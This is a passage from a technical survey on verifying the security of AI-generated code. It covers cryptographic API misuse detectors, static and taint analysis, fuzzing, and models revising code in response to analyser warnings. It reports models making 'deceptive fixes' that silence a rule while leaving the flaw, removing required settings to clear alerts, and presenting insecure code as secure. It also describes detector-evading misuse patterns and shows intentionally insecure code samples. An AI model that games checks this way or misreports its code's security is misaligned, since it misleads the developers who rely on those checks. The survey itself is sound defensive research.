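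Alsaid and colleagues also tried to plan the repaired files. Of 96 repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 80 removed the targeted finding, but only 38 files could be planned and only 10 had no findings left. The last two figures make the repairs look worse than they were. Older findings were bound to remain because they had told the model to leave unrelated resources alone, and many of the files could not be planned in the test setup even before the repair.

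The study also reports that 10 of 14 repairs to real-world files were "deceptive fixes", which stopped the rule from flagging the file but left the danger in place. Nine of the 10 involve rule CKV2_AWS_11, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a ban on unlimited permissions. Vargas and colleagues list it as a rule about network traffic logs. Unless someone resolves that conflict, the rate isn't reliable evidence of how often models evade a rule.

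Security fixes can also stop a configuration from deploying. In Vargas and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote an encryption key and a log that each depended on the other, so Terraform could create neither. Configuration that deploys may still be insecure. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) let models revise their CloudFormation templates for up to ten rounds. Depending on the model, between 54.6% and 91.6% then deployed, but Vargas and colleagues report that only 8.4% complied with the security rules.

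*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) describes a pipeline that tests for both. The pipeline applies OPA rules and Checkov, then deploys the configuration to LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS on a local machine, and finally to a temporary cloud account. A trial deployment shows that the cloud accepts the configuration, but the company still has to write tests of what the configuration should do. For example, one test could request a file from the reports bucket without logging in and check that access is refused, while another could request the website the same way and check that the page is returned.

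## Checking the use of cryptographic libraries

Most programs that use encryption call a library for it, and the mistakes are usually in how they call it. *CrySL* (Krüger, Späth and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of 269 published vulnerabilities related to cryptography. Faults in a library caused 46 of them, and code that misused a library caused the other 223.

Misuse of cryptographic libraries suits automatic rules because the error is often visible in the call itself. The code uses an outdated algorithm, passes a constant where the library needs a random value, repeats a step too few times, or calls methods in the wrong order. Almost no program has a good reason to encrypt data with a constant key, so a rule against doing so needs few exceptions, unlike a rule against public storage buckets.

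Suppose a model writes this Java code to encrypt a report with a password:

```java
byte[] salt = "acme-backup".getBytes();
PBEKeySpec spec = new PBEKeySpec(password, salt, 100, 256);
byte[] key = SecretKeyFactory.getInstance("PBKDF2WithHmacSHA256")
                             .generateSecret(spec).getEncoded();
spec.clearPassword();
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding");
c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, new SecretKeySpec(key, "AES"));
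byte[] out = c.doFinal(report);
```

The code contains three errors, but ordinary tests pass because it runs and a matching function can decrypt the result. *CryptoGuard* (Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for Java with 16 rules, three of which apply here.

| Error | Rule that catches it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The salt, a value mixed into the password, is a constant | No constant may reach the salt argument | An attacker can compute the keys for common passwords once and try them on every file |
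| The library repeats its calculation only 100 times | At least 1,000 iterations | Each guess at the password costs the attacker very little |
| The cipher uses ECB mode | No ECB mode | Identical blocks of text produce identical encrypted blocks, so patterns remain visible |

The threshold of 1,000 is now far too low. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends 600,000 iterations for this function, so code with 5,000 would satisfy the rule and still be weak.

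### CrySL and CogniCrypt

A tool can't easily learn these rules from existing code. Krüger and colleagues cite a study in which 88% of 11,748 Android apps broke at least one basic rule, so the most common usage is often wrong. They therefore designed CrySL, a language in which cryptography experts describe correct use, and CogniCrypt, which turns the descriptions into a static analysis and reports any code that departs from them. This is part of the rule for `KeyGenerator`, the Java class that creates random keys:

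```
SPEC javax.crypto.KeyGenerator
ORDER
  GetInstance, Init?, GenKey
CONSTRAINTS
  algorithm in {"AES", "Blowfish"};
  algorithm in {"AES"} => keySize in {128, 192, 256};
ENSURES
  generatedKey[key, algorithm];
```

The `ORDER` line means that the program must call `getInstance`, may then call `init`, and must finish with `generateKey`. CogniCrypt converts the line into a state machine that defines which calls are allowed at each point. It then follows each object through the program and checks whether the calls on it occur in an allowed order. The constraints list the permitted algorithms and key sizes.

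The last line connects this rule to others. If the program uses `KeyGenerator` correctly, CogniCrypt labels the key `generatedKey` and records the name of the algorithm with it. The rule for `Cipher` requires that label with a matching algorithm. A key made for Blowfish therefore fails the check when used in an AES cipher, and a key typed into the code always fails because it has no label.

Rules can also forbid a method. The rule for `PBEKeySpec`, the class in the example above, forbids the constructor that takes no salt. It also requires a call to `clearPassword` after the object is created, so CogniCrypt would report an error if the model left out that call.

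An allowlist of this kind blocks a weak algorithm even if nobody has thought to ban it, but it also rejects correct code that the experts didn't foresee. The list itself can be wrong. This one permits Blowfish, which CryptoGuard flags as too weak, so a program that uses Blowfish can pass one tool and fail the other while both work as designed.

### Tracing an argument back to its origin

CryptoGuard starts from a sensitive argument, such as the key a program passes to a cipher, and traces its value back to where it came from. The statements that affect the value form a backward slice.

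In an example from Rahaman and colleagues, a program reads its encryption key from a configuration setting called `pass.key`. If the setting is missing, the program uses the text `defaultkey`. CryptoGuard traces the key in three steps:

1. The cipher's key comes from `key.getBytes("UTF-8")`, which converts text to bytes.
2. The text in `key` comes from another method, so the search moves to the code that called this one.
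3. That code obtained the text from `getKey("pass.key")`, which returns either the setting or `defaultkey`.

The slice now contains three constants, but only `defaultkey` can end up as the key. `UTF-8` is the name of an encoding and `pass.key` is the name of a setting. CryptoGuard has five refinements that discard constants like the last two, and others such as array sizes. These refinements removed 76% of the alerts on 46 Apache projects and 80% of those on 6,181 Android apps.

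The researchers checked the remaining 1,295 Apache alerts by hand and judged 1,277 correct, a precision of 98.6%. They counted an alert as correct if the code broke the rule, whether or not this caused harm. The developers of Apache Spark, for example, agreed that their code used a weak random number generator but said the code was not security-critical. The share of alerts that point to real harm is therefore lower than 98.6%, by an unknown amount.

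To save time, CryptoGuard follows calls that branch off the main path only one level deep. It missed a key written as `parseHexBinary("6A5B7C8A")` because it didn't analyze the conversion method and treated the constant as an identifier. Rahaman and colleagues consider such code highly unlikely in practice, but that may be optimistic for generated code, since sample keys are often written in hexadecimal.

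### Results on CryptoAPI-Bench

The same team built CryptoAPI-Bench, a set of small Java programs, most of which contain a deliberate misuse. The first version had 112 test cases. The table compares four detectors on the six rules that all of them cover. In the basic cases the error is within one method, while in most advanced cases the value passes through other methods or fields.

| Detector | Basic: precision | Basic: recall | Advanced: precision | Advanced: recall |
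|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coverity | 100% | 93% | 100% | 17% |
| SpotBugs | 100% | 93% | 23% | 7% |
| CrySL rules | 71% | 71% | 36% | 24% |

CryptoGuard's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Its own team wrote the tests, although a different member led that work, and *CRYLOGGER* (2020) notes that the benchmark has no cases for rules that CryptoGuard doesn't support. Across all 16 rules, CryptoGuard missed 11 of roughly 90 misuses, a recall of about 88%.

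SpotBugs does worse on advanced cases than on basic ones because it mostly matches patterns in the text, which is enough for a short snippet but not for an application that keeps its settings in a separate class. CrySL's false alarms came mainly from strict rules, such as the one that rejects any key not made by a key generator. Strict rules are more acceptable for new code than for old code, because a model can easily rewrite a new function.

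### Mutated misuses

*Mutation-based Evaluation of Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors* (Ami, Marsden and colleagues, 2021) tests whether detectors still find a misuse when its form changes slightly. The first part appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022 as *Why Crypto-detectors Fail*.

The researchers collected 105 kinds of misuse from 40 sources and chose 19 that detectors could be expected to catch. They then wrote 12 operators, each of which rewrites a misuse in a different form that still compiles. A program inserted the rewritten misuses into 13 Android apps and four parts of a large Java project, which produced 20,303 mutants. The researchers ran nine detectors on these mutants and examined 350 that detectors had missed. They counted a miss as a flaw in the detector only if its documentation claimed to cover that misuse.

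They found 19 flaws. Four of them show the range:

| How the misuse was written | Detectors that missed it |
|---|---|
| Algorithm name in lower case: `Cipher.getInstance("des")` | CryptoGuard and QARK |
| Name stored in a variable first: `String a = "DES"; Cipher.getInstance(a)` | QARK and a tool that the researchers agreed not to name |
| Name assembled as the program runs: `"DE$S".replace("$", "")` | All except Xanitizer |
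| Certificate check that raises an error only under an impossible condition | CryptoGuard, QARK and two services that run CodeQL |

The 19 flaws occurred 76 times across the nine detectors because many tools share them. In 45 of those cases, the tool caught the plain form of the misuse and missed only the mutated one.

For 17 of the 19 flaws, the researchers found code similar to their mutants in real projects or forum posts, though some of the mutants look contrived. In one Stack Overflow post, a developer describes trying several versions of a faulty certificate check to get an app past Google Play's screening. A model that edits its code until a checker stops flagging it could hide a flaw in the same way without intending to deceive.

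The number of mutants a tool caught is a poor measure of its recall, because the same misuse appears in thousands of places. Ami and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the tools.

CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt read only part of any large Android app, because they didn't handle apps whose code is split across several files. CryptoGuard also skipped every class whose package name ended in "android", which excluded the LastPass and LinkedIn apps. These were two of the worst problems, and neither involved mutation.

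CryptoGuard's developers accepted three patches from the researchers, for the split apps, the skipped packages and the lower-case names. CogniCrypt's developers said they were working on split apps. They also agreed that when their tool can't analyse a call, it should flag the call for a person to inspect instead of producing an ambiguous result, as it had done. Xanitizer's developers consider any misuse in scope if an analysis can easily detect it without running the program. The developers of the CodeQL services wanted evidence that a pattern was common in real code before changing their rules.

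In the 2026 extended version of the study, Ami and colleagues added five commercial detectors and retested newer versions of most of the original nine. They found six more flaws.

### How often models misuse these libraries

*An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (2024) tested ChatGPT on 48 programming tasks covering five Java security interfaces. It judged whether each program was valid, used the right interface, and used it securely. Security needs a separate check because an insecure program, unlike most invalid ones, may work for years without visibly failing.

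*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) measured newer models on Java tasks, with prompts that described only the task.

| Model | Valid programs, of 1,080 | Valid programs with a detected misuse | Valid and free of detected misuse, of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 973 | 58.5% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,019 | 36.6% | 60% |

The misuse rate varied widely between tasks. The detector flagged a misuse in every valid program that Llama wrote for symmetric encryption, key derivation or certificate validation, but in none of those it wrote for digital signatures. These rates include the detector's own errors. The zero for signatures could mean that Llama writes them well or that the detector has few rules for them.

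Evidence for other languages is weaker. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) found that models repeat familiar human mistakes and also call functions that don't exist. The compiler rejects those calls, but the other mistakes are harder to catch because general analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep lack rules for many cryptographic errors and no specialised tool for Rust is in wide use. The study therefore used a custom detector.

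Go has more tools, but they check for different kinds of misuse. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (Andersson and Monperrus, 2026) sorted the rules of four detectors into 14 kinds of misuse. CodeQL covers five, and is the only one of the four that looks for code that fails to check the signatures of login tokens. The four tools reported 7,473 misuses in 328 open-source projects, nearly all presumably written by people. Nobody has established which of these reports are correct, so the study shows how the tools differ but not how accurate they are.

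### Language models as detectors

A language model can also review the code. *Beyond Rules* (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2025) compared four families of language models with the rule-based tools CryptoGuard, CogniCrypt and Snyk Code. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, beat those tools on CryptoAPI-Bench and on a set of mutated misuses from Ami and colleagues.

This is plausible, since a model can recognise `"DE$S".replace("$", "")` as DES without a rule for it. But CryptoAPI-Bench has been public for years, so its tests may have been in the models' training data. Prompts can also be tuned to a benchmark. *ChatGPT's Potential in Cryptography Misuse Detection* (2024) optimised its prompt on CryptoAPI-Bench, then used a second benchmark to check whether the improvement carried over.

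A model's assessment of the same code can also change from one run to the next, and a misleading comment or variable name may affect it. Models seem better suited to sorting the alerts of a rule-based detector, where some knowledge of the code's purpose helps, than to approving code.

Another way to resolve disguised names is to watch the calls while the program runs. CRYLOGGER does this, and tests suggest that it finds misuses that static tools miss and raises fewer false alarms. However, it can check only the code that runs.

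### When the right call is not enough

Most detectors flag MD5, an old hash function, because attackers can produce two inputs with the same hash. Apache Hadoop's developers defended their use of it, saying they only need to detect accidental damage to stored files. MD5 is clearly unsafe for passwords, because attackers can buy tables that reverse the hashes of typical passwords.

A common example of harmless use is a cache key, the label under which a program stores a result for later, but MD5 is harmless there only if no attacker can influence what goes into the cache. Andersson and Monperrus describe a vulnerability in Beego, a Go web framework that used MD5 for its cache keys. An attacker who could create two inputs with the same key might overwrite a legitimate entry and serve a malicious response in its place.

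Replacing a forbidden function may stop the warning without fixing the problem. A model told not to use MD5 may switch to SHA-256, which is sound for most purposes and appears on lists of approved algorithms. But SHA-256 is a bad choice for passwords because it is fast, which lets an attacker try billions of guesses. Password storage needs a deliberately slow function such as Argon2 or bcrypt. Enforcing that automatically requires identifying which inputs are passwords, and usually the only way to do this is to guess from a variable's name.

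Calls that are individually correct can also form an insecure protocol. Suppose an app encrypts each payment request with a fresh random value and an approved cipher that detects tampering. If the requests contain no serial numbers, an attacker can record one and send it again, and the server will accept it as genuine and pay twice, even though every call follows its rule. Real cases can be just as hard to see. In 2025, a flaw in Traefik, a tool that routes web traffic, meant that turning on certificate verification disabled it.

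A custom cipher defeats these detectors completely:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < data.length; i++)
    data[i] ^= key[i % key.length];
```

This loop combines the data with a repeating key, and anyone who knows a little of the original text can recover the key. It calls no cryptographic library, so CogniCrypt has no object to follow and CryptoGuard has no argument to trace. Ami and colleagues left custom ciphers out of their tests for similar reasons. A company that knows which functions are supposed to encrypt data can require each of them to call an approved library, and an automatic check can then flag any that don't.

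### What a clean result is worth

| Misuse | Value of a clean result |
|---|---|
| A banned algorithm or mode, written out in the call | Strong evidence, if the tool read the file and has a rule for that name |
| Too few iterations or a short key, written as a number | Strong evidence that the value meets the rule's threshold, which may be out of date |
| A constant key or salt that passes through several methods | Fairly good evidence from a tool that traces values, weak evidence from a pattern matcher |
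| A custom certificate check | Weak evidence, because a false condition can hide the flaw |
| A hash function that is wrong for its purpose | Little evidence |
| A flawed protocol or a custom cipher | No evidence |

If CryptoGuard's recall of 88% and precision of 98.6% held for code from GPT-5.5, which has a misuse rate of 36.6%, about 6.5% of the code that passed the check would still contain misuse. This estimate is rough because the inputs come from different kinds of code and different definitions of misuse, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

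A company can move more of its code into the top two rows of the table by requiring models to write algorithm names and iteration counts directly in the call. The checker can then reject any call whose values it can't read, such as a name that the program assembles as it runs. This rule doesn't catch faulty certificate and hostname checks, which account for 10 of the 19 flaws that Ami and colleagues found. A library that offers only safe choices goes further by preventing the model from choosing an unsafe algorithm or mode.

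## Finding vulnerabilities with static analysers

The detectors in the previous section look for misuse of one kind of library. General static analysers use the same two methods, matching patterns in the code and tracing values through it, to look for many kinds of vulnerability. Three are common in research on generated code: Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL. Bandit matches patterns in Python programs, much as Semgrep does for many languages. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code*, CodeQL first converts a program into a database that includes graphs of how data flows, then runs queries on it to find particular weaknesses.

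### Patterns, sources and sinks

Suppose a model writes this Python function for a web shop:

```python
@app.get("/invoices")
def find_invoice():
    number = request.args["number"]
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'")
```

A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as the invoice number changes the condition to `number = '' OR '1'='1'`. This condition is true for every row, so the function returns all the shop's invoices.

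A pattern matcher first turns the code into a syntax tree, which records its structure and leaves out details such as spacing. The tree for the database call looks like this:

```
call db.execute
  +
    +
      text "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '"
      variable number
    text "'"
```

A Semgrep rule for this flaw could be `db.execute("..." + $X + "...")`, where `"..."` stands for any fixed text and `$X` for any expression. The rule matches the tree above, but it would also match if `number` were a harmless constant, and it would not match if the model had built the query on an earlier line.

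Taint analysis instead works out whether untrusted data can reach a dangerous operation. It needs three lists:

- sources, where outside data enters the program, such as `request.args`
- sinks, where that data can do harm, such as the first argument of `db.execute`
- sanitisers, which make the data safe, such as `int()`, which fails on anything that isn't a number.

In the example, the analysis takes four steps:

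1. `request.args["number"]` is a source, so its value is tainted.
2. The assignment copies that value, so `number` is tainted.
3. Joining tainted text to other text gives tainted text, so the whole query is tainted.
4. The query is the first argument of `db.execute`, which is a sink, so the analyser reports the path from the third line to the fourth.

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABSENTIA* that injection means the same thing in every application. So someone can write the lists once for a language and its libraries, and everyone else can use them.

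### The same flaw missed, and a false alarm

The lists don't cover a company's own code. Suppose the company has a database package called `acme_store`, and the model uses it:

```python
    number = request.args["number"]
    return acme_store.run_query(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'")
```

The flaw is the same, but no published rule lists `run_query` as a sink. If the company installs `acme_store` separately, the analyser also can't follow the data into that package, so it reports nothing.

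Now suppose the package also has a function that rejects any text containing something other than digits:

```python
    number = acme_store.digits_only(request.args["number"])
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'")
```

This code is safe, but an analyser that treats the output of unknown functions as tainted will raise a false alarm. Treating that output as clean avoids the false alarm, but the analyser would then miss the injection if the function only trimmed spaces.

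The company can add both functions to the lists, but it will have to update them again when someone writes another helper. Lunghi and colleagues cite research that found both kinds of error in FlowDroid, a mature taint analyser for Android apps, because fixed lists don't account for an app's purpose. A tool called IRIS uses a language model to identify a project's sources and sinks, then uses CodeQL to trace the data between them.

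### How much vulnerable code passes

The first section's residual rate of about 32% for CodeQL is based on figures from *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, in which Firouzi and Ghafari compared analysers with human reviewers. GPT-4o wrote ten Python programs for each of 108 tasks, criticising and revising its own drafts. Each task targeted one weakness from the CWE list. One reviewer labelled all 1,080 programs, and a second labelled one program per task. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable.

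| Check | Recall | Precision | Vulnerable share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | 39% |
| CodeQL | 0.34 | 0.67 | 32% |
| Semgrep | 0.54 | 0.52 | 30% |
| Flag only what both tools flag | 0.30 | 0.76 | 32% |

The last column applies the residual-rate formula to each tool's recall and precision. These imply that about 68% of CodeQL's verdicts and 63% of Semgrep's matched the reviewers' labels, but the paper reports 61% and 65%. The recall and precision are probably more reliable than the reported agreement rates, because they reproduce the share of programs that each tool passed.

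About 210 of Semgrep's roughly 437 flags were on programs that the reviewers had labelled secure, even though Semgrep and the reviewers passed similar shares of the programs (60% and 61%). Rejecting every program that either tool flags would raise recall to about 0.58, but about 30% of the programs that passed would still be vulnerable, because around half of the flags would be wrong.

The reviewers judged each program only for its task's target weakness. A program they labelled secure may contain a different flaw, so the true vulnerable share could be higher than 39%, and some apparent false alarms may be correct. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports more favourable figures, with a precision of 82% for CodeQL and 74% for Semgrep. An expert checked whether each alert in a sample of generated projects was a real instance of the weakness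 it named. Because the expert checked only alerts, these figures don't measure how many flaws the tools missed.

Both tools missed a flaw in a check that GPT-4o had written itself. The program was supposed to redirect visitors only to `example.com`, and it tested each address with a regular expression. An address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` may pass that test, but a browser treats `example.com` as a username and opens `evil.com`. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure, and fixed it only after the researchers mentioned the risk.

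Recall also depends heavily on the choice of test programs. Lunghi and colleagues measured how well alerts from Semgrep and Bandit predict insecurity on three sets of Python tasks. The table shows their results for working programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The values in the last column again come from the formula.

| Task set | What decided that a program was insecure | Insecure before the check | Recall | Precision | Insecure share of what passes |
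|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% | 62% |
| BaxBench | Attacks on the running application | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% | 42% |
| RiskyPy | A language model | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% | 27% |

Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern that a rule could match, so the analysers missed nearly all of them. RiskyPy includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, so the analysers' high recall on it is expected. But they flagged secure and insecure programs in RiskyPy almost equally often, and only one program in ten passed.

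### Attacking the code that passed

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tried to exploit code that analysers had found nothing wrong with. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples. The tools flagged 701 and passed 654.

An agent built on GPT-5.4-nano then read the 654 samples and proposed 394 possible flaws in 235 of them. A second agent, built on the same model, wrote attacks and ran them in a container without network access. It made five attempts to assess each flaw, and a flaw counted as confirmed if at least three succeeded. The second agent confirmed flaws in 83 samples. In another 12, it saw signs of the flaw but no complete exploit. These 95 samples are 14.53% of those that had passed.

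That share is a poor estimate for ordinary generated code, because the samples came from collections of deliberately vulnerable or risky programs. Of the 120 confirmed flaws, 106 came from RedCode, which tests whether coding agents will carry out dangerous tasks, and two came from SecurityEval, which contains more ordinary programming tasks.

Using the same model to propose and test the flaws is also a problem, since it may make the same error in both steps, and no human expert checked the verdicts. The second agent confirmed all 29 flaws that the first had proposed in two categories of weak randomness. Proving such a flaw often only requires showing that the program uses an ordinary random number generator, which both agents can recognise by reading the code.

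The true number of exploitable files could also be higher, because the second agent attacked only what the first had proposed. The study is better evidence that analysers lack working rules for some weaknesses. Neither tool reported any weak password hashing (CWE-916) or missing authorisation (CWE-862) in the whole collection, but the agents confirmed nine cases of the first and six of the second.

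### Which weaknesses a rule can describe

| Weakness | Example | What a rule has to contain | How well rules work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous call | `eval(text)`, which runs text as code | The name of the function | Well at finding the call, less well at judging whether it is harmful |
| Injection | The invoice search above | Sources, sinks and sanitisers | Fairly well, if the lists cover the code |
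| Missing authorisation | Any customer can open any invoice | Who may see which invoice | Badly |
| Flawed business logic | The shop accepts an order for −3 items | The shop's own rules | Hardly at all |

Duarte and colleagues give an example of missing authorisation, shortened here:

```python
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    return Invoice.query.filter(Invoice.id == invoice_id).first()
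```

The function checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice is theirs. Adding the condition `Invoice.account_id == current_user.id` fixes this. The flaw involves no dangerous data flow, and the same function would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices. To find the flaw, a checker needs a specification of who may do what. Duarte and colleagues write this as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), between a user *u* and a resource *r*. The checker also has to look beyond this function, because code elsewhere may already limit customers to their own invoices.

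CodeQL and Semgrep have some rules for authorisation, which mostly look for the standard checks of particular frameworks. Duarte and colleagues ran both tools on the code behind 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source projects. Neither tool found any of the flaws. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings, of which only 66 were even in the right place.

A rule that only requires a permission check before every sensitive operation would still accept a faulty check. In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a faulty check in a business-intelligence platform. Before deleting an access token, the program calls a permission library to check whether the user may delete a token belonging to a given owner. But it gives the current user as the owner instead of looking up whose token it is. The check therefore always succeeds, and any user who knows the identifier of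 someone else's token can delete it.

According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), web applications seldom come with an explicit access-control policy, so researchers have built tools that infer one from the code. One of these, MACE, checks whether an application enforces authorisation consistently. Such a tool can find the one function where a programmer forgot a check, but if the check is missing everywhere, the code provides little basis for inferring that it is needed.

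Language models can also infer a policy. Duarte and colleagues' system first lists every route, or address where the application accepts requests. For each route, a model works out what the code should guarantee and looks for a request that would break the guarantee. The system found 19 of the 30 flaws, while the same model found three when exploring the code on its own. However, many of the system's reports are wrong. A stronger model confirmed 51% of them, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. The results also vary between runs. On the eight smallest applications, the system found 68% of the flaws in an average run, but only 50% of the flaws in every one of the five runs.

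Yang and colleagues rely less on the model's judgment. Their model lists each access to stored data and any check that protects it, and a conventional program then verifies the check by tracing where the compared values come from. In the token example, that program finds that none of the values comes from the stored token and rejects the check. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, the system flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, compared with 46.7% for the same model alone. But the program does not examine any access that the model fails to list.

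Whether business logic is correct depends even more on facts outside the code. The line `total = price * quantity` gives a negative total if a customer orders −3 items, and the shop might then pay the customer. In another shop, negative quantities may be the normal way to record returns. Someone has to write down the shop's rule before any program can enforce it.

### Tests, fuzzing and sanitisers

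A test is often the easiest way to write down such a rule. For the invoice function, a test could log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and check that the application refuses. This would catch the missing condition however the code is written, but only for the functions and users that the tests cover. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, the tests may repeat the code's errors about the policy.

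Fuzzing runs a program on very large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Most modern fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep varying the inputs that reach new code. *AIJon* (2026) describes the method as having "low to zero false positives", because each report comes with an input that makes the program fail. Developers use fuzzing on the Linux kernel and Chromium.

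Many memory errors don't crash a program, so developers usually combine fuzzing with sanitisers. Despite the name, these are unrelated to the sanitisers in taint analysis. They are checks that the compiler builds into the program, which report an error as soon as it happens. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) lists what the three main ones detect:

| Sanitiser | Errors it detects |
|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | Access outside a block of memory, use of memory after the program has freed it, and freeing memory twice |
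| MemorySanitizer | Reading memory before the program has put anything in it |
| UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer | Integer overflow, use of a null pointer, and division by zero |

Fuzzing can only find flaws in code that the inputs reach, and someone has to write a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to the code under test. Language models can do some of this work. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports anecdotal claims from participants in an industry meeting that inputs written by models had increased coverage two or three times. *SAFuzz* (2026) applies fuzzing to generated code, with a model writing both the harness and the test of whether the program behaved correctly. Models don't always improve fuzzing. When *AIJon*'s model added hints to programs to guide the fuzzer, the fuzzer triggered some bugs sooner and about as many later.

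Fuzzing and sanitisers are most useful for C and C++, where memory errors are common. They would not catch the invoice flaw, because showing an invoice to the wrong customer doesn't crash the program.

### Giving the warnings back to the model

Models can revise ordinary code in response to warnings, as they do with infrastructure configuration. Lunghi and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with three models. In Steering, one of their own methods, Semgrep checks the code after each new line. If it raises an alert, the system deletes the code from the flagged line onward, adds the warning and some advice to the prompt, and has the model continue from there.

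The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three.

| Share of programs | Without Steering | With Steering |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy: works and has no alerts | 10.0% | 57.1% |
| RiskyPy: works and is secure | 52.5% | 64.4% |
| BaxBench: works and has no alerts | 43.3% | 44.8% |
| BaxBench: works and is secure | 38.9% | 28.6% |

Steering improved security on RiskyPy, but counting alerts makes the improvement look about four times as large as it was. On BaxBench, Steering did harm, mainly because the model removed the network setting that the tasks required (see the first section). The two other models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family, did not improve significantly on any task set.

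Much of the gain on RiskyPy may not need an analyser. When DeepSeek criticised and revised its own code without one, 63.5% of the programs both worked and were secure. This took about 18 times as many output tokens as writing the code once, while Steering took 1.7 times as many.

Whether a warning helps depends on how hard the fix is. With one Semgrep rule, the model gets an instruction to replace Python's standard XML parser with a safer one, which usually means changing a line or two. DeepSeek solved the problem in 30 of 99 cases and broke the program in two cases. Replacing `eval` is harder, because the program needs another way to do the same job. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases without breaking a program, but Qwen2.5-72B solved two of 63 and broke the program in 23.

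A company that feeds an analyser's warnings back to a model should therefore leave out any that conflict with the task, and it needs a separate test of whether the resulting code is secure. Across four methods and three models on RiskyPy, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of working programs that were secure rose significantly in only two. Researchers who use an analyser to score models trained to write secure code may likewise be measuring the absence of alerts rather than security.

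### When an analyser is worth running

Static analysers take very little time and compute. Bandit and Semgrep scanned all of Pourleyli and colleagues' 1,355 samples in 77 seconds, while the two agents took almost 29 hours and used 96 million tokens on the samples that passed. An analyser's results are also repeatable, so a developer can confirm that a fix removed an alert.

Static analysers can be accurate on the problems they were designed for. Only CodeQL and IRIS did better than Duarte and colleagues' system on the injection flaws in a synthetic Java benchmark. Analysers also find real vulnerabilities in mature software. In *Flaw And Order*, Kosman started from CodeQL alerts and found eight flaws that received CVE numbers, including one each in Redis, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel.

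However, those flaws were hidden among many other alerts. CodeQL raised 90,288 alerts on Redis, FFmpeg, Linux and the download tool curl. Kosman estimates that reviewing them at three minutes each would take 4,514 hours, or about two working years. He had a language model answer questions about the code, such as how large each block of memory was, and then discard false alarms. For one rule about copying memory, this cut 189 alerts to 16, two of which were real flaws. Kosman doesn't report how many real flaws the model discarded.

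A language model can also replace the analyser. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) compared the two approaches on ten C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Three language models scored between 0.75 and 0.80, while SonarQube scored 0.26, CodeQL 0.39 and Snyk Code 0.55. But the projects had at most 5,500 characters each, so a model could read a whole project at once. Some of the flaws were outdated dependencies, which a lookup in a vulnerability database would find more reliably than either approach. The models also often gave the wrong location for a flaw.

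Gnieciak and Szandala recommend language models for a broad early review and rule-based analysers for "high-assurance verification". The second recommendation is sound only for narrow rules. An analyser can establish that a file contains no direct call to `eval`, so a ban on such calls belongs in the grade "settled within a stated scope". But analysers catch only some injection flaws, so they can't establish that a program is free of them, and they usually can't determine from the code alone whether authorisation is correct.

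As with infrastructure scanners, a company can let a short list of precise rules block code automatically and treat the other alerts as suggestions for a reviewer. The rule suggested above for cryptographic libraries, that values must be written directly in the call, also works for `db.execute`. Its first argument would have to be fixed text. This rejects both the vulnerable version and the safe one with `digits_only`, but the model can instead pass the invoice number separately in a parameterised query.

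## Removing whole classes of vulnerability by construction

The parameterised query at the end of the previous section prevents injection without anyone having to trace data through the program. A check can confirm from the syntax alone that every query is parameterised, instead of analysing the program's behaviour to determine whether a visitor's text can change a query.

Removal by construction means choosing a language, library or generator in which programmers and models can't write a class of vulnerability in ordinary code. Most of these systems have an escape hatch, a marked feature that switches the guarantee off. A program can search for that feature exactly, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

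### Ownership and bounds checks in Rust

C and C++ programs can read memory after freeing it or write past the end of an array, and attackers use both errors to take over programs. Rust, a language for the same kinds of low-level software, prevents them in code that doesn't use the keyword `unsafe`. Suppose a model writes this:

```rust
let report = String::from("March invoices");
let title = &report;
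drop(report);
println!("{}", title);
```

The compiler rejects it, for reasons that follow from a few rules about ownership:

1. `report` owns the text. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope.
2. `title` borrows the text, so it refers to the same memory.
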